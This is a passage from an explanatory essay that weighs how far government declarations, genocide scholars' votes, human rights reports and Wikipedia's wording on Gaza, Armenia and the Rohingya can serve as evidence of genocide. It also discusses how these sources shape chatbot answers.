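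Still, Lammy did more than leave the matter to the courts. The committee had asked whether Britain's duty to prevent genocide already applied, given that it still supplied parts to the global F-35 fighter programme. He accepted that a serious risk of genocide is enough to trigger the duty, so he could not answer the committee's question by deferring to the courts. Just Security's *Yet Again* objects that he shifted from the risk of genocide to whether the government had found intent, and that he rejected the ICJ's interim orders as a warning even though the judges had repeatedly found a "real and imminent risk" to Palestinians' rights.

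Amnesty International UK reports that an earlier government assessment, made in September 2024 and disclosed in a court case about arms exports, found "no serious risk of genocide occurring". The opposite finding would have made the exports much harder to defend, which is a reason not to treat the assessment as disinterested, though it may still be correct. After a UN commission accused Israel of genocide in September 2025, another minister, Baroness Chapman, restated the policy and said, "we do not ascribe genocide."

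Britain has not applied the policy entirely consistently. IBAHRI (2026), the human rights institute of the International Bar Association, lists five genocides that Britain had recognised by July 2026 after court decisions: the Holocaust, the genocides in Rwanda, Srebrenica and Cambodia, and the genocide of the Yazidis. But the Nuremberg tribunal convicted nobody of genocide. IBAHRI also says the government had recognised genocide in Darfur but quietly withdrew this in August 2023.

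IBAHRI's main complaint is that British courts have no power to make the determinations that ministers say they are waiting for. A bill sponsored by Lord Alton would let senior courts make preliminary findings of genocide or of a serious risk of it. The bill passed its second reading in the House of Lords in July 2026.

On 23 November 2026, four days after the ICJ's judgment, Britain formally recognised the genocide against the Rohingya, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK leads global action with major new measures against Myanmar military*. IBAHRI's list of five is therefore out of date.

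### The Armenian genocide

As many as 1.5 million Armenians died in the Ottoman Empire between 1915 and 1917, through massacres, deportations and marches into the Syrian desert, according to historical estimates. Turkey, the empire's successor, denies that this was genocide. It argues that the death toll is exaggerated and that the Ottoman authorities were legitimately fighting Armenian separatists in a civil war, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel moves to recognise Armenian genocide in major policy reversal* (2026). But fighting separatists doesn't explain why the authorities marched civilians into a desert. In his annual message on 24 April 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that "all Ottoman subjects suffered deeply". Many did, but that doesn't show what the authorities intended for the Armenians.

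The states that recognise the Armenian genocide include France, Germany, Canada, Russia and the United States. The American position has varied by office and by president. The Armenian Weekly's *President Donald Trump sides with Turkey’s denial of the Armenian Genocide* (2026), an advocacy column, traces official acknowledgement to a document the United States sent to the ICJ in 1951. Buchwald and Keith found that later administrations avoided the subject because of relations with Turkey, a NATO ally, and that they said it should be left to historians. Both houses of Congress passed resolutions of recognition in 2019. Biden used the word "genocide" in April 2021 and in each of the next three years.

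Trump has avoided the word "genocide" in every year of both his terms. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance visited the genocide memorial in Armenia, and a post on his X account containing the word later disappeared. The Armenian Weekly calls this denial, but avoiding the word is not the same as rejecting the charge, and Congress's 2019 resolutions still stand. An accurate answer would be, "Congress and President Biden recognised the Armenian genocide, but President Trump does not use the term."

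Israel refused for decades to recognise the Armenian genocide, for fear of antagonising Turkey. On 28 June 2026 its cabinet unanimously approved a resolution recognising it. Azatutyun's *Israeli Government Recognizes Armenian Genocide* reports that the resolution still needed the approval of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and that it was unclear whether the government would seek a vote before the October elections. A model should check whether the Knesset has approved the resolution before it describes the recognition as complete.

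The Israeli foreign minister, Gideon Saar, cited "extensive and unambiguous historical documentation". Most of that documentation had existed for decades, but Israel's relationship with Turkey had deteriorated badly during the war in Gaza. Turkey replied that Israel was trying to cover up a genocide of its own. Azernews' *Yerevan's peace agenda faces new test after Israel's genocide decision* (2026), from an Azerbaijani outlet hostile to the decision, also links the timing to the decline in relations with Turkey. It adds that Israel had also wanted to protect its ties with Azerbaijan, a major oil supplier. Even if Saar had a political motive, he may still have been right about 1915.

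Armenia's government has stopped campaigning for recognition of the Armenian genocide as it tries to improve relations with Turkey. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan announced this in 2025, and in August 2026 the MP Sargis Khandanyan confirmed that recognition was no longer a priority, according to PAN.am's *Armenia no longer prioritizes Genocide recognition, MP says* (2026). If fewer states recognise the genocide in the coming years, the end of Armenia's campaign may be one reason.

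### What a count of states measures

In June 2026 Saar counted 32 countries that recognised the Armenian genocide, while The Jewish Chronicle counted 35. Azernews gives 32 but also says Israel would be the 35th. The lists may differ on whether a parliamentary motion or a president's statement counts as recognition, so a model that gives a number should cite its source.

A precise count of recognitions would still be a poor measure of the evidence. The 32 governments mostly drew on the same historical research instead of investigating separately, and each also considered its relations with Turkey. Another recognition tells us little about 1915 if the government would have recognized the genocide on weaker evidence, or had long withheld recognition despite strong evidence. Using the count to measure the evidence also means treating Israel's decades of silence as if Israel had doubted the facts.

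These constructed answers show the difference:

- "Yes, it was genocide, because 32 countries recognise it."
- "Yes. Ottoman authorities deported and killed Armenians in a systematic attempt to destroy them. Many states recognise this as genocide, though Turkey denies it."

If three states withdrew their recognition, the first answer would have a weaker reason and the second would need no change to its verdict.

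### When a declaration deserves weight

Governments can draw on intercepted communications and satellite images that other observers may not have, and the US State Department's lawyers check the evidence against the Genocide Convention. A government that declares genocide may face pressure to impose sanctions or send troops. It may also risk a quarrel with an ally, as Biden did with Turkey when he recognized the Armenian genocide in 2021. A declaration that works against a government's interests is better evidence than one that serves them, because the government had a reason to stay silent.

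Governments choose when to investigate atrocities and when to announce their conclusions. The US executive branch discussed Iraq's attacks on the Kurds in 1988, when Iraq was a useful counterweight to Iran, but accepted the conclusion that they were genocide only in 1995, after the US had fought a war against Iraq. When Bellinger and Avril Haines introduced Buchwald and Keith's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, they hoped it would help officials make determinations in a way "consistent with U.S. foreign policy interests". That is a sensible aim for a government, but foreign policy interests are a poor basis for choosing cases if the goal is to find out which atrocities were genocide. The determination against China, a rival, therefore needs more independent support than an equally well-documented finding against an ally would.

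### The test of the Rohingya

Canada's House of Commons declared the crimes against the Rohingya a genocide in September 2018, and so did US Secretary of State Antony Blinken in March 2022. In November 2026, the International Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about the 2017 killings. In this case, a model that relied on either declaration would have given the Court's answer years before the ruling.

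The Canadian motion endorsed the findings of the UN fact-finding mission, whose reports the ICJ also used, so the vote was not independent evidence. The American determination had stronger support because the State Department had commissioned its own interviews with refugees in 2018. This supports giving weight to governments that investigate. Yet the United States waited about four years after those interviews to use the word "genocide", and new evidence alone is unlikely to explain the delay.

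Neither country was a close ally of Myanmar, so we can learn little from the case about how reliable governments are when an ally is accused. The vote at the ICJ was also close. If The Gambia had lost, the declarations would now look premature, even though the governments would have made them on the same evidence.

Even the American position on the Myanmar case was not stable. The US government declared the events at issue genocide in 2022. Regan reports that in October 2026 the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, accused the ICJ of using the case to try to lower the threshold for genocide. He said others could use a lower threshold against American soldiers.

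## How much weight do genocide scholars and human rights organisations carry?

A scholars' association has no alliances or arms exports to protect, and it can publish a verdict years before a court does. A human rights organisation can also publish that early, and it may have interviewed survivors itself. But neither has to hear the accused, and phrases such as "experts agree" or "human rights groups have concluded" can hide large differences in who the experts or groups were and what they concluded. Most of the examples here come from the war in Gaza, because scholars and campaigners have published so many verdicts on it.

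### Who the genocide scholars are

The International Association of Genocide Scholars (IAGS) was founded in 1994 and has about 500 members. It holds conferences and publishes a peer-reviewed journal. On its website, the IAGS says it aims to draw academics, activists, artists, survivors, journalists, lawyers and others into the study of genocide. Members don't need an academic qualification. According to The Jerusalem Post, they pay $30 to $125 a year, depending on income, and can vote on resolutions by email.

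The International Network of Genocide Scholars (INoGS) is smaller than the International Association of Genocide Scholars (IAGS) and has a narrower membership rule. The *INoGS Constitution* (2020) lets scholars and students of genocide and other collective violence apply to join. A mostly European group of researchers founded the network in 2005, partly because they thought the IAGS spent too much effort on declarations and too little on research.

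Any IAGS member can propose a resolution, which then goes to a committee for comments. As a dissenting member explains in The Forward, it passes if at least 20% of paid-up members, plus one, take part and two thirds of the voters approve. With 500 paid-up members, 68 people could pass a resolution if only 101 voted. The association has used this procedure for other cases, including those of the Armenians and the Rohingya.

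### The vote on Gaza

The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed its *IAGS Resolution on the Situation in Gaza* on 31 August 2025. The resolution declares that Israel's policies and actions "meet the legal definition of genocide" in Article II of the Genocide Convention. It also accuses Israel of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and says the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 included international crimes.

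The association did not release details of the vote at first. The Associated Press (2025) later clarified that 28% of some 500 members took part and that 86% of those who voted were in favour. Jewish Insider (2025) gives the count as 108 in favour, 18 against and three abstentions. These figures match only roughly. The 108 supporters are 86% of the voters excluding abstentions, or 84% including them. The 129 voters would be 26% of 500 members, so a turnout of 28% suggests a membership of about 460. With either membership figure, between a fifth and a quarter of the members voted in favour.

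Some news reports overstated this support. The Siasat Daily's *Israel committing genocide in Gaza, says leading global scholars’ association* says 86% of the 500 members supported the resolution, which would be 430 people. The Jewish Chronicle, in an article critical of the association, reports that 28% of members voted in favour, but 28% was the turnout, so this figure is also too high. A model that retrieved either article could repeat its error and attribute it to the association.

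### Objections to the vote

Critics argued that such a low turnout could not represent the field. The association replied that members had 30 days to vote and that 28% was within its usual range, according to JTA's *Hundreds of scholars call on genocide scholars group to retract declaration*. Turnout was somewhat higher, at about 35%, when the association voted on the 1971 killings in Bangladesh. In that vote, 218 of 626 members took part and 208 approved. The members who did not vote on Gaza can't be counted as either supporters or opponents. People with strong views are more likely to vote, and some members may not have voted because they don't think an association should issue verdicts.

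The objection to open membership is partly a distraction. Pro-Israel activists signed up under names such as Adolf Hitler and Emperor Palpatine to show how easy it was, but they did so after the vote had closed, so they can't have affected it. The association defended its policy as a way to include survivors, artists and people without formal qualifications, and it says most of its members are academics. That may well be true, but the ballot was secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 108 supporters had studied Gaza or international law.

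The Jerusalem Post also reported that membership had spiked since October 2023, which could suggest that people joined to condemn Israel. The association's public directory grew from 150 names that month to 440 in September 2025. But the directory is a poor guide to total membership, since the association counted 626 members for the Bangladesh vote in 2023.

Sara Brown, a genocide scholar who works for the American Jewish Committee and has served on the advisory board of the International Association of Genocide Scholars, told The Media Line in *Only 28% of Scholars Association's Members Voted on Gaza Genocide Resolution* that the association's leaders promised an online meeting to debate the Gaza resolution and then cancelled it. She also said that moderators deleted a dissenting message from the members' mailing list. Emails that Tress saw for *Genocide experts demand 'scholars' group rescind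 accusation against Israel* confirm the change of plan. The association's rules don't require such a meeting, and its leaders told members that they had followed the rules, but they did not explain the lack of debate or name the people who drafted the resolution.

A debate might have improved the text, but it might not have changed the result, because about 25 of the 108 supporters would have had to switch sides.

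### Errors in the resolution

The ICJ found only that some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible. The resolution misreports this as a finding that it is "plausible that Israel is committing genocide". Israel's government was right on this point when it complained, in a statement quoted by Israel National News, that the association "even manages to misrepresent what the ICJ has said".

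Another passage goes further than its source. To support its statement that the killing and injuring of more than 50,000 children in Gaza "constitutes genocide", the association cites an argument six countries made in the ICJ case about Myanmar. The countries made the weaker claim that attacks on children provide "an indication of the intention to destroy a group", which judges weigh alongside other evidence.

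These two errors show why a model should take the ICJ's position from the ICJ itself, even when a scholars' association has summarised it. They don't show that the association's conclusion is wrong.

The resolution's critics also made legal errors. Within days, about 180 people and institutions calling themselves Scholars for Truth About Genocide signed an open letter demanding that the association withdraw the resolution. They pointed out its mistake about the ICJ, but they also argued, in Tress's summary, that a state commits genocide only if genocide is its "sole intent", and that a state acting in self-defence cannot be guilty of it. The ICJ's test is whether an intent to destroy the group is the only reasonable inference, and the Court confirmed in 2026 that this intent can exist alongside other aims. Self-defence may make genocidal intent harder to prove, because it may help explain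 why an army attacked, but it doesn't excuse genocide.

### Votes, letters, surveys and single opinions

An association's vote shows what the members who voted thought of one particular text. Because the number of eligible voters is known, readers can calculate turnout.

Nobody knows how many people read an open letter and declined to sign it, so the number of signatories mainly measures how well the organisers publicised it. The letter against the resolution eventually had 514 signatories, including the historian Benny Morris, the former war crimes prosecutor Eli Rosenbaum, advocacy groups and graphic designers. Two people were listed without having agreed to sign. Norman Goda, a Holocaust historian who rejects the charge of genocide, told The Media Line that he found a veterinarian and a specialist in medieval Islamic art among the 800 or 900 self-described experts who signed a letter from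 the other side. Tress notes that the letter against the resolution had more signatories than the resolution had supporters, but this comparison is almost no evidence of what genocide scholars think.

A survey could give better evidence of opinion in the field if researchers first listed the specialists and then asked all of them, or a random sample, the same question. The association cites no such survey. The nearest thing is a May 2025 article in the Dutch newspaper NRC, which interviewed seven prominent scholars and found them almost unanimous that Israel was committing genocide. Journalists chose the seven, so their agreement doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks.

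One scholar's opinion represents nobody else, but it can be better evidence than any of these because the scholar must give reasons that readers can check. A change of mind is especially informative. In January 2024 the Israeli scholar Shmuel Lederman wrote of "genocidal violence" in Gaza rather than genocide. He later concluded that it was genocide, and dated his change of view to April 2024. The historian Omer Bartov also moved from a warning in 2023 to a firm accusation. A model that cites either of them should give the date of the statement, because the scholar may have since abandoned that view.

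### What would support "scholarly consensus"

When the resolution passed, Sergey Vasiliev, a professor of international law who isn't a member of the association, said the assessment had become "mainstream within academia" (van den Berg, 2025, *Genocide scholars confirm Israel is committing genocide in Gaza*). "Mainstream" is a weaker and safer word than "consensus", because a view can be mainstream while a substantial minority rejects it.

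A writer would need evidence about the scholars who haven't spoken, as well as those who have, to say there is a consensus that an event is genocide. A well-designed survey with a high response rate would be good evidence. So would a review of the research that recorded every specialist who had examined the question and the definition each one used. It would also help if scholars from different disciplines and political backgrounds had reached the same conclusion independently, and if most remaining objections came from outside the field.

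The Armenian genocide meets this standard fairly well, because historians from many countries, including some from Turkey, have worked through the archives for decades. Gaza doesn't meet it yet. Lederman found broad agreement by mid-2024 among genocide scholars who had expressed a view, but Goda and the historian Jeffrey Herf still reject the charge. Most genocide scholars who have taken a public position probably call Israel's conduct genocide, but the evidence supports no broader claim and doesn't cover the scholars who have kept quiet.

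Even a real consensus among scholars might rest on a different definition of genocide from the Convention's. Many scholars include political groups among the possible victims, or count the destruction of a people's social and cultural life. Lederman would also count a policy whose genocidal consequences the policymakers could foresee, whereas courts applying the Convention have required that they aimed to destroy the group.

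In its resolution on Gaza, however, the association chose the Convention's legal definition of genocide over a historical or sociological one. The resolution is therefore open to legal criticism, and an expert in the history of mass violence isn't necessarily an expert on how courts infer intent.

### Three human rights organisations on Gaza

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Israeli organisation B'Tselem have each published a long investigation. Their conclusions differ, though writers often list all three as having found genocide.

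| | Amnesty International | Human Rights Watch | B'Tselem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| Subject | The first nine months of the war | The cutting off of water | The war as a whole, within a longer history |
| Main evidence | Interviews, air strikes, satellite images, officials' statements | Interviews, satellite images, officials' statements | Testimony, data on deaths and destruction, officials' statements |
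| Approach to intent | The Convention's test, read less strictly | The Convention's test, which it did not declare met | Destruction of a society, wider than the legal definition |
| Conclusion | Israel committed genocide | Extermination and "acts of genocide"; may amount to genocide | Israel is committing genocide |

Amnesty interviewed 212 people and examined 15 air strikes in detail. It also analysed 102 statements in which Israeli officials and others dehumanised Palestinians, called for crimes against them or justified such crimes. It concluded that Israel, intending to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza, had killed members of the group, caused them serious bodily or mental harm and inflicted living conditions calculated to destroy the group.

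Human Rights Watch limited its investigation to water. It concluded that Israel had deliberately deprived people in Gaza of the water they needed to survive, and that this was the crime against humanity of extermination. It also considered the deprivation one of the five acts of genocide listed in the Convention. It was more cautious about intent, writing that the pattern of conduct, together with some officials' statements, "may amount to" the crime of genocide. A model's answer that "Human Rights Watch concluded that Israel committed genocide" omits this caution.

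B'Tselem stated its conclusion without reservation, but based it on a different idea of what Israel was destroying. It described coordinated and deliberate action to destroy Palestinian society in the Gaza Strip, and placed this in the context of decades of Israeli rule over Palestinians. This approach is close to Lemkin's idea of genocide, but most courts require an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically. Much of B'Tselem's evidence, such as the killings and the hunger, also bears on physical destruction, so a lawyer could use it without adopting B'Tselem's definition.

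Israel rejected all three reports. Its foreign ministry called Amnesty's report fabricated, and an Israeli government spokesman answered B'Tselem by pointing to the amount of aid that had entered Gaza. Aid is relevant because a state that wanted to destroy a population would have reason to block it, but the argument depends on how much aid Israel let in, when, and under how much foreign pressure. Amnesty's Israeli branch also did not accept the finding of genocide, though it thought Israel might have committed crimes against humanity. The branch's disagreement is harder to dismiss as hostility to Amnesty, and it came from people who accepted much of the factual record.

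### Amnesty's argument about intent

Amnesty's most contested argument concerns the ICJ's test that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from a state's conduct. Armies at war nearly always have a military aim. Amnesty argued that if any such aim counted as another reasonable explanation, no court could ever find genocide during an armed conflict, and it considered this too narrow a reading of the case law. It asked instead whether Israel's conduct as a whole showed an intent to destroy Palestinians in Gaza, either alongside the aim of defeating Hamas or as a means to it, and concluded that such intent was the only reasonable inference.

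Critics accuse Amnesty of changing the law to get the result it wanted. Tress reports a similar charge against the groups that the IAGS cites, that they "reinterpreted the legal definition of genocide". The accusation has some merit, since Amnesty openly disagreed with the strict reading, and a court that preferred that reading might have rejected its conclusion. But Amnesty kept the requirement of specific intent and argued about how to prove it.

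The Myanmar judgment supports Amnesty's point about mixed aims but does not support a looser standard of proof. Amnesty's evidence may still not satisfy the Court, mainly because of Milanovic's objection that most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting. Amnesty partly answers this objection by choosing 15 air strikes in which it found no evidence of a military target, but judges would want to know how typical those strikes were.

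Cohen and Shany object that the Myanmar judgment blurs the line between genocide and other mass crimes, and their objection would also apply to Amnesty's reasoning. A reader who agrees with them can accept nearly everything Amnesty documented and still prefer to call it crimes against humanity.

### Amnesty on El Fasher

In its July 2026 report on El Fasher, Amnesty found crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing but did not call the events genocide, although a UN mission had already inferred genocidal intent from them. Amnesty could have cited the UN and used the stronger term at little risk. This is evidence against some critics' suspicion that human rights organisations choose the gravest word available because it attracts attention.

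Xinjiang is a similar case. The US government called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide in January 2021. Later that year, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch each reported crimes against humanity instead. Human Rights Watch said it had not documented the intent required for genocide, but did not rule it out.

This restraint makes the organisations' findings of genocide more informative, because we would learn nothing from the word if they used it for every atrocity. A less flattering explanation is that Amnesty applied a stricter test in Sudan than in Gaza. Since the labels alone can't show whether it did, we would have to compare its reasoning about intent in the two reports.

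A model should also not treat Amnesty's report as a rejection of the UN mission's finding. Ethnic cleansing and genocide can occur together, so a finding of one does not disprove the other.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model answers, "Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, B'Tselem, leading scholars and the International Association of Genocide Scholars have all concluded that Israel is committing genocide." This constructed answer seems to offer five separate reasons. The links in the association's resolution show that they overlap:

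1. The association acknowledges several organisations for reports "concluding that Israel is committing genocide". It includes Human Rights Watch among them, even though the address of the linked page refers to "extermination" and "acts of genocide".
2. It links to Amnesty's report twice, once as evidence that Israel restricted food and aid and once as a finding of genocide. Another link leads to an Amnesty news item about Israeli organisations that had reached the same conclusion.
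3. It links to B'Tselem's report, which came out on 28 July 2025, the date on which the resolution's text was "current".
4. Its links for scholarly opinion include an interview with Melanie O'Brien, the association's own president. They also include the NRC article about seven scholars and a Middle East Eye report about a newspaper investigation that found top scholars unanimous, which appears to be the same article.

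The model's answer therefore counts Amnesty, B'Tselem and the scholars twice, once in their own right and again as part of the association's grounds. It also repeats the association's overstatement about Human Rights Watch. There is nothing improper about citing earlier work, but it is a mistake to add up the names as if each body had reached its conclusion independently.

The casualty figures also come through a chain of citations. The association gives more than 59,000 deaths as an official UN estimate. Brown checked the citation and told The Media Line that the UN document attributes the figures to Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry and notes that the UN has not yet verified them. The ministry's figures may still be accurate, but a model that cites the ministry, the UN and the association for the death toll is relying on a single source.

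Several reports of genocide are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators are three times as likely to report genocide when it has occurred as when it has not, and that a reader begins with even odds. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If two of them only repeated the third, the odds would be 3 to 1, or 75%. Real reports are usually partly independent. Amnesty and B'Tselem each gathered their own testimony but also drew on many of the same public statements by Israeli officials, so a mistranslated speech could mislead both.

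An organisation that cites another's finding hasn't necessarily relied on it, since its investigators may have finished their own work first and then mentioned that others agree. To estimate how many independent reasons there are to call an event genocide, a model would have to check what each body observed for itself. Human Rights Watch's page on the "hallmarks of genocide" in El Fasher, for example, reports the UN mission's finding, so it adds no evidence beyond the mission's own report.

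The constructed answer would be better if it named fewer authorities and described each more exactly: "Amnesty International and B'Tselem investigated and concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Human Rights Watch found acts of genocide but did not declare the intent proven. The largest association of genocide scholars, citing these and other reports, also called it genocide, in a vote in which 28% of members took part."

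## Which web pages and Wikipedia articles shape the answer?

A language model can name the ICJ when its only source, from training or a search, is a news report or an encyclopedia article about the Court. The answer then names the Court but uses wording that a journalist or volunteer editor chose.

### What gets lost on the way

Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" is an obvious choice for search software when a user asks about genocide in Gaza. According to its introduction in late 2026, the ICJ had ordered Israel to halt its Rafah offensive, which is only one of the two ways lawyers can read the May 2024 order. Further down, the article quoted the Genocide Convention's definition but left out two of the five acts, the prevention of births and the transfer of children. It also used the criminal term "guilty" for the ICJ's finding against Myanmar.

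Small errors like these can help show which sources a model has used. If an answer attributes exactly those three acts to the Convention, it may well be based on this article, or a page copied from it, instead of the treaty. This is only a clue, because a model can also shorten a list by itself. A link beneath the answer is better evidence that the search software found a page, but it doesn't show that the page determined the verdict. Material learned in training usually has no link.

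The introduction also lists a UN special committee, a UN commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars, several human rights groups, governments and many scholars as having recognised the genocide. That sentence doesn't mention that 28% of the association's members voted or that the commission used a lower standard of proof than a court, so a model relying on it alone could name all these authorities but not give those details.

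### From "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide"

Until July 2024, Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article was titled "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) describes how the title changed. On 3 May, editors began discussing three replacements: "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". In such a discussion, editors say which title they prefer and why. An uninvolved editor, called the closer, then decides the outcome based on both the arguments and how many editors support each title.

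Joe Roe, an archaeologist at the University of Bern according to his user page, closed the discussion. He counted roughly 23 editors for "question", 26 for "accusation" and 32 for "genocide", with some editors supporting more than one title. When another editor challenged him, he put the split at around 31 to 27 in favour of "Gaza genocide" over the two alternatives combined, a majority of about 53%. Roe also gave less weight to comments that didn't appeal to Wikipedia's policies, such as bare assertions that there was no genocide in Gaza, and he found more of those on the losing side. He concluded that there was a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide".

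The winning side argued mainly that reliable sources used the phrase. Editors compiled a list of what scholars and other experts had said, and cited articles in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, a Holocaust historian who saw a consensus among genocide scholars, and a professor who saw one among human rights lawyers. They also cited a Brookings poll of Middle East scholars, in which a third called Israel's military actions genocide and 41% chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll is poor evidence of a consensus, because most respondents didn't choose genocide and most scholars of the Middle East don't specialise in genocide.

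Opponents replied that enough experts rejected the charge for the title to break Wikipedia's rule against judgmental titles. One former editor told the newspaper that the side with more people searching will find more sources that agree with it. That is a reasonable worry about any list that volunteers compile during a dispute, but it doesn't show that this list was wrong. Roe found that the opponents had not convincingly rebutted the list.

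Roe was deciding what to call an article, not whether Israel had committed genocide. Many of the title's supporters argued that a title only names a subject and doesn't assert that it is real, as with Wikipedia's article "Extraterrestrial life". The article's first sentence at the time was consistent with that view, since it reported that experts, governments and others had accused Israel of genocide. A model that reads the title doesn't see this reasoning, which is on a separate discussion page.

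### From a name to a statement of fact

Later in 2024, editors again drew on a survey of academics' views when they decided to add Gaza to Wikipedia's "List of genocides", which requires "significant scholarship" classifying an event as genocide. The editor who closed the discussion, signing as Marshall, acknowledged that the matter "remains contested" but found that academics who called it genocide clearly predominated. *‘It’s not close’*, a press report that a user reposted on a forum, quotes him as writing, "We follow the scholars." One editor asked the Jewish Journal whether this was a consensus among experts or "just a consensus among motivated academics".

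By November 2025 the first sentence of the article on Gaza, which used to report accusations, defined the Gaza genocide as the ongoing, intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza by Israel. Editors call this writing in "Wikipedia's voice", meaning that the encyclopedia asserts the claim without attributing it to anyone. Wikipedia is therefore stating that the genocide is happening and that Israel is carrying it out, so editors can't defend the sentence by arguing that a title merely names a subject.

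Wikipedia's related articles are more cautious. The one on the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 is titled "Allegations of genocide in the October 7 attacks", and its summary box lists Hamas and other groups as "accused". The box on the Gaza article lists Israel as "perpetrator", so a model given both boxes gets the claim against Hamas as an accusation and the claim against Israel as a fact. Some editors call this a double standard. An experienced moderator of these disputes told the Jewish Journal in 2024 that it might not be one if academic sources call only one of the events genocide.

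### Jimmy Wales objects

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the "Gaza genocide" article on its discussion page on 2 November 2025. He complained that it presented a "highly contested" claim as fact (Semafor, *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality*, 2025). He also told CNN it was one of the worst entries he had seen in a long time (Wilmot, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, 2026). He suggested that the article instead open by saying that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide.

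Jimmy Wales is chair emeritus of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, but he has no more say over an article than any other editor. According to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*, he argued that neutrality is "non-negotiable" and that no agreement among editors can override it. The editors disagreed with him about whether a neutral article should state what most of the experts they had counted believed, not about whether the article should be neutral.

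Editors had already spent a lot of time weighing the evidence, and many resented Wales's intervention. One told him to "show your homework and argue your position", Wilmot reports. CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights organisation, also criticised him in a letter that December. It called him unfit to comment because he had described himself as a strong supporter of Israel and had accepted a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Those facts are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

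Wales had a point about the first sentence, because the ICJ hasn't ruled and the evidence doesn't establish a consensus among scholars. But his own wording didn't tell readers who was on each side or how many there were, so a model that repeated it would be cautious but uninformative.

Some reports overstated Wales's role. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025) first said that he had locked the page, then corrected this. An editor had locked it on 28 October, after other disputes and before Wales wrote anything about it.

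More than a year later, the title and the unattributed first sentence were still in place. But the introduction also included Israel's denial and a statement that some academics and countries challenge an "increasing consensus" among scholars.

### Campaigns to edit Wikipedia

Organised groups have tried to influence these articles. Shlomit Lir, a Haifa University researcher and Wikipedia editor, says she has identified more than 100 people who systematically edit against Israel's legitimacy, according to Globes' *100 האנשים שהפכו את ויקיפדיה לנשק נגד ישראל* (February 2026, in Hebrew). She describes them as a varied group with an ideological affinity. Editors who share a political view may well edit in the same direction without being organised, so counting them isn't enough to show a campaign.

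The evidence is better for misconduct by smaller numbers of editors. In April 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest disciplinary body, banned two editors from the whole site for misconduct outside it. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) says the committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a chat channel run by Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian campaign group. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* reports other bans of editors on both sides, after disputes that included whether to call the war in Gaza genocide.

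Another organisation, Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, trains young people in Gaza to write about the war on Wikipedia in Arabic and English. The third round of its "WikiRights" project concentrates on what it calls Israeli genocide. *Hamas-tilknyttet organisasjon trener aktivister til å forme Israel-dekningen på Wikipedia* (2026), published by Internasjonale Kristne Ambassade Jerusalem, a pro-Israel Christian group in Norway, calls Euro-Med Hamas-linked, mainly because Israel has listed or sanctioned some of Euro-Med's leaders. This shows how Israel views those leaders, but not whether the trainees' edits were false or whether any of them stayed on Wikipedia.

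Politicians have also put pressure on editors. Two Republican members of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation that sought the identities of anonymous editors who had criticised Israel, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025). If editors expect Congress to expose them, some will stop working on the subject and leave the wording to those who remain.

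### Does the title decide a model's verdict?

Both sides of the dispute say Wikipedia shapes what chatbots tell people. Globes warns that language models learn from Wikipedia articles. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) makes the same claim to support the opposite complaint, that Israel's supporters are attacking the site to control AI. Both sides have an interest in making Wikipedia's influence sound important. Semafor, which has less reason to do so, wrote that chatbots get "a large percentage" of their information from Wikipedia but gave no figure.

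Wikipedia's share of the links in chatbot answers is a limited measure of how much it shapes those answers. The share depends heavily on which questions and products a researcher tests, and it doesn't capture what a model learned in training. A model might also cite Wikipedia for the date of a battle when its verdict on genocide came from somewhere else.

The wording probably has some effect. A Wikipedia title tends to spread to other sites, so a model may meet it many times in training. Critical coverage also repeats it, as in Ynet's headline about Wales, which contains "Gaza genocide" in quotation marks. During retrieval, a short excerpt of a page is most likely to include the title and first sentence. A model that receives "the Gaza genocide is" as background may then treat the verdict as given, much as ChatGPT and DeepSeek accepted the word when a question referred to "the Armenian genocide".

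These are inferences from how the systems work, and the recorded answers limit what they can explain. In August 2025, Grok answered the question with yes, no and undecided within about two days, when Wikipedia had already used the title "Gaza genocide" for more than a year. The title didn't change, so it can't explain why the answers differed, and it wasn't enough to make them agree. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to give a model two copies of the article that differ only in the title or first sentence.

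### The state media that chatbots cite

On 20 May 2026, Forum AI, an American startup that evaluates chatbots, published a study of the sources chatbots cite. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In 35% of answers to foreign policy questions, the chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's Global Times and CGTN or Russia's RT. The figure was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. If all four answered the same number of questions, Claude and Gemini must have averaged about 22%.

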